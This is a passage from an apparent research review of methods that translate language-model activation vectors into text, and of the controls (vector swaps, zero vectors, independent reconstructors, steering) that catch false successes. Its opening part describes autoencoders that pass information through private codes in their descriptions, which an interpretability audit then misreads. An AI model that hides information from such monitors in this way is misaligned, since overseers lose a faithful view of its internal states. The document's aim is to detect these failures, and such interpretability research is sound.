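Replacing the reconstructor with one trained without the pair's descriptions exposes the codes, because the new one hasn't learned the convention. After the replacement, the share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Private codes have so far appeared only in these small models. The released autoencoder seems instead to mention specific facts that mostly aren't in the vector it reads.

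Rewarding the decoder for claims that affect the reconstruction changed the form of its sentences but didn't improve the audit results. Dingeto instead trains the target model so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its hidden states. The codes disappeared in the small models. In a pretrained 160-million-parameter model, a new decoder stated the chosen facts correctly 44 to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. But this changes the model under study, and developers have to choose the facts in advance, which means a probe could read them anyway.

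Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a text can identify a vector without describing what the vector does. They prefer tests that change the model and observe its behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some. In one, the description of a vector from a half-finished couplet mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme far better than a reconstruction score does. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a test still can't show whether a state is a "belief" or something else, such as a representation of the instructions, because both could respond to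 steering in the same way.

### The argument for a frozen decoder

Pepper and colleagues' design suggests another approach, which is to leave the system little room to learn shortcuts in the first place. The argument for a frozen decoder with a tiny connector has three premises:

1. The model that produced a vector reads it best.
2. Fine-tuning the decoder erodes this advantage.
3. A map with few parameters can't learn shortcuts that depend on the input.

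The first premise holds almost automatically for a tiny connector, because a scale and a bias can't translate one model's directions into another's, so the decoder has to be the target model or a close relative. The comparisons of self-decoding and cross-decoding showed that the advantage of self-decoding mostly disappears with a large, well-trained connector. Self-decoding also makes it harder to tell whether the answer comes from the vector, since the decoder has the same knowledge as the target and can answer from that knowledge without any sign of it in the answer.

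There is little direct evidence for the second premise. None of these studies showed that tuning a decoder that could already read vectors made it worse at reading them. Tuned oracles beat untrained ones on PersonaQA, and tuning gave Zhao and colleagues slightly better reconstructions. However, tuning does change the decoder's answers when it has no vector. The Qwen oracle revealed censored facts, and the LoRA weights in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* learned to answer classification questions without the connector. Tuning therefore adds behaviors that a researcher must measure. It also means the decoder is no longer the model under study, even if it reads that model's vectors just as well.

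The third premise is the strongest, because a scale and a bias can't memorise training labels the way Pepper and colleagues' full matrix did. Freezing the decoder doesn't guarantee this protection, since the connector can also be large. The connector in Zhao and colleagues' mismatch test had roughly 120 million parameters, going by its stated dimensions. Yet it didn't memorise the unrelated texts in four passes through the data, and its training loss stayed at 3.08, compared with 1.33 for correct pairs.

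But a small parameter count limits only what training adds. The bias is a learned prior, and without a vector it can lead the decoder to describe a particular composer. The decoder also keeps its original language prior. Patchscopes in its raw form has no trained parameters, yet in the PersonaQA experiment it still gave correct answers about people only the decoder had information about. The frozen weights already associate names with likely countries, so the connector doesn't need to learn that association.

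The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect fewer *learned* shortcuts, but it doesn't justify skipping the controls. Its practical advantage is that feeding in the zero vector makes the connector's own prior easy to inspect.

### Which controls suit which method

The table pairs each kind of system with the controls that address its most likely failure.

| System | Most likely source of a false success | Suitable controls |
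|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, untrained decoder | the decoder's knowledge and the prompt | swap vectors between texts; ask about facts the decoder doesn't know |
| Raw vector, tuned decoder | answers common in training; text inversion | swap vectors; run without a vector; compare with a model that reads the text |
| Tiny connector, frozen decoder | the bias; the decoder's knowledge | feed in the zero vector; swap vectors; train a bias with no vector |
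| Large connector | memorised or typical answers | train on mismatched pairs; swap the connector's outputs; remove them to test the LoRA weights |
| Any decoder that reads a sequence | text inversion | keep the tokens and change the context; block attention to the prompt |
| Natural language autoencoder | a correct gist with false details; private codes | change single claims; use an independent reconstructor; steer the target model |

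Vectors should be swapped only between examples of the same question. If most answers to that question are "No", a decoder that always says "No" will score well with any vector, so swapping vectors won't lower its score. Vectors from other questions may be unusual enough to lower the score even if the decoder wasn't getting its answers from the vector.

For text inversion, the comparison model should receive all the text the vectors could have drawn on. The decoder's vectors carry traces of the whole prompt, so a comparison model that gets only the last five tokens is too weak a baseline. In the backtracking test, a language model answered none of 181 questions from the tokens at the point of reading, but 51 when it also had the user's prompt.
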